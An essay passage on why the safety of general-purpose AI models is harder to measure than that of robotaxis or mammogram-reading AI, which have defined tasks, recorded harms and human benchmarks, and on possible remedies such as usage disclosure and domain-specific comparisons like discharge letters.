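Driverless cars and medical AI both had a defined task. A robotaxi has to get someone across town without hitting anything, and an AI that reads mammograms has to find cancer. Police reports, insurance claims and cancer registries already recorded the harms in these fields, and decades of data showed how well people do the same jobs. Without that human benchmark, people could not tell whether 0.67 injury crashes per million miles is high or low.

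Equivalents are hard to find for a general-purpose model. There is no obvious unit like the mile, since one conversation may be about a recipe and the next about a drug overdose. Bad advice may cause harm months later, and the person harmed may never connect it to the advice. No human does everything the model does, so there is nobody to compare it with. The harms that worry people most, such as help with a biological weapon, are too serious to measure by waiting for them to happen and counting them.

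Developers could be required to publish how much people use their models and for what. Even most robotaxi companies don't publish how many miles their cars drive. A hospital that uses a general model to write discharge letters could compare the number of errors in them with the number in letters written by doctors. The comparison would be good evidence about discharge letters but little evidence about the model's other uses, just as Waymo's record on city streets was little evidence about its safety on freeways.
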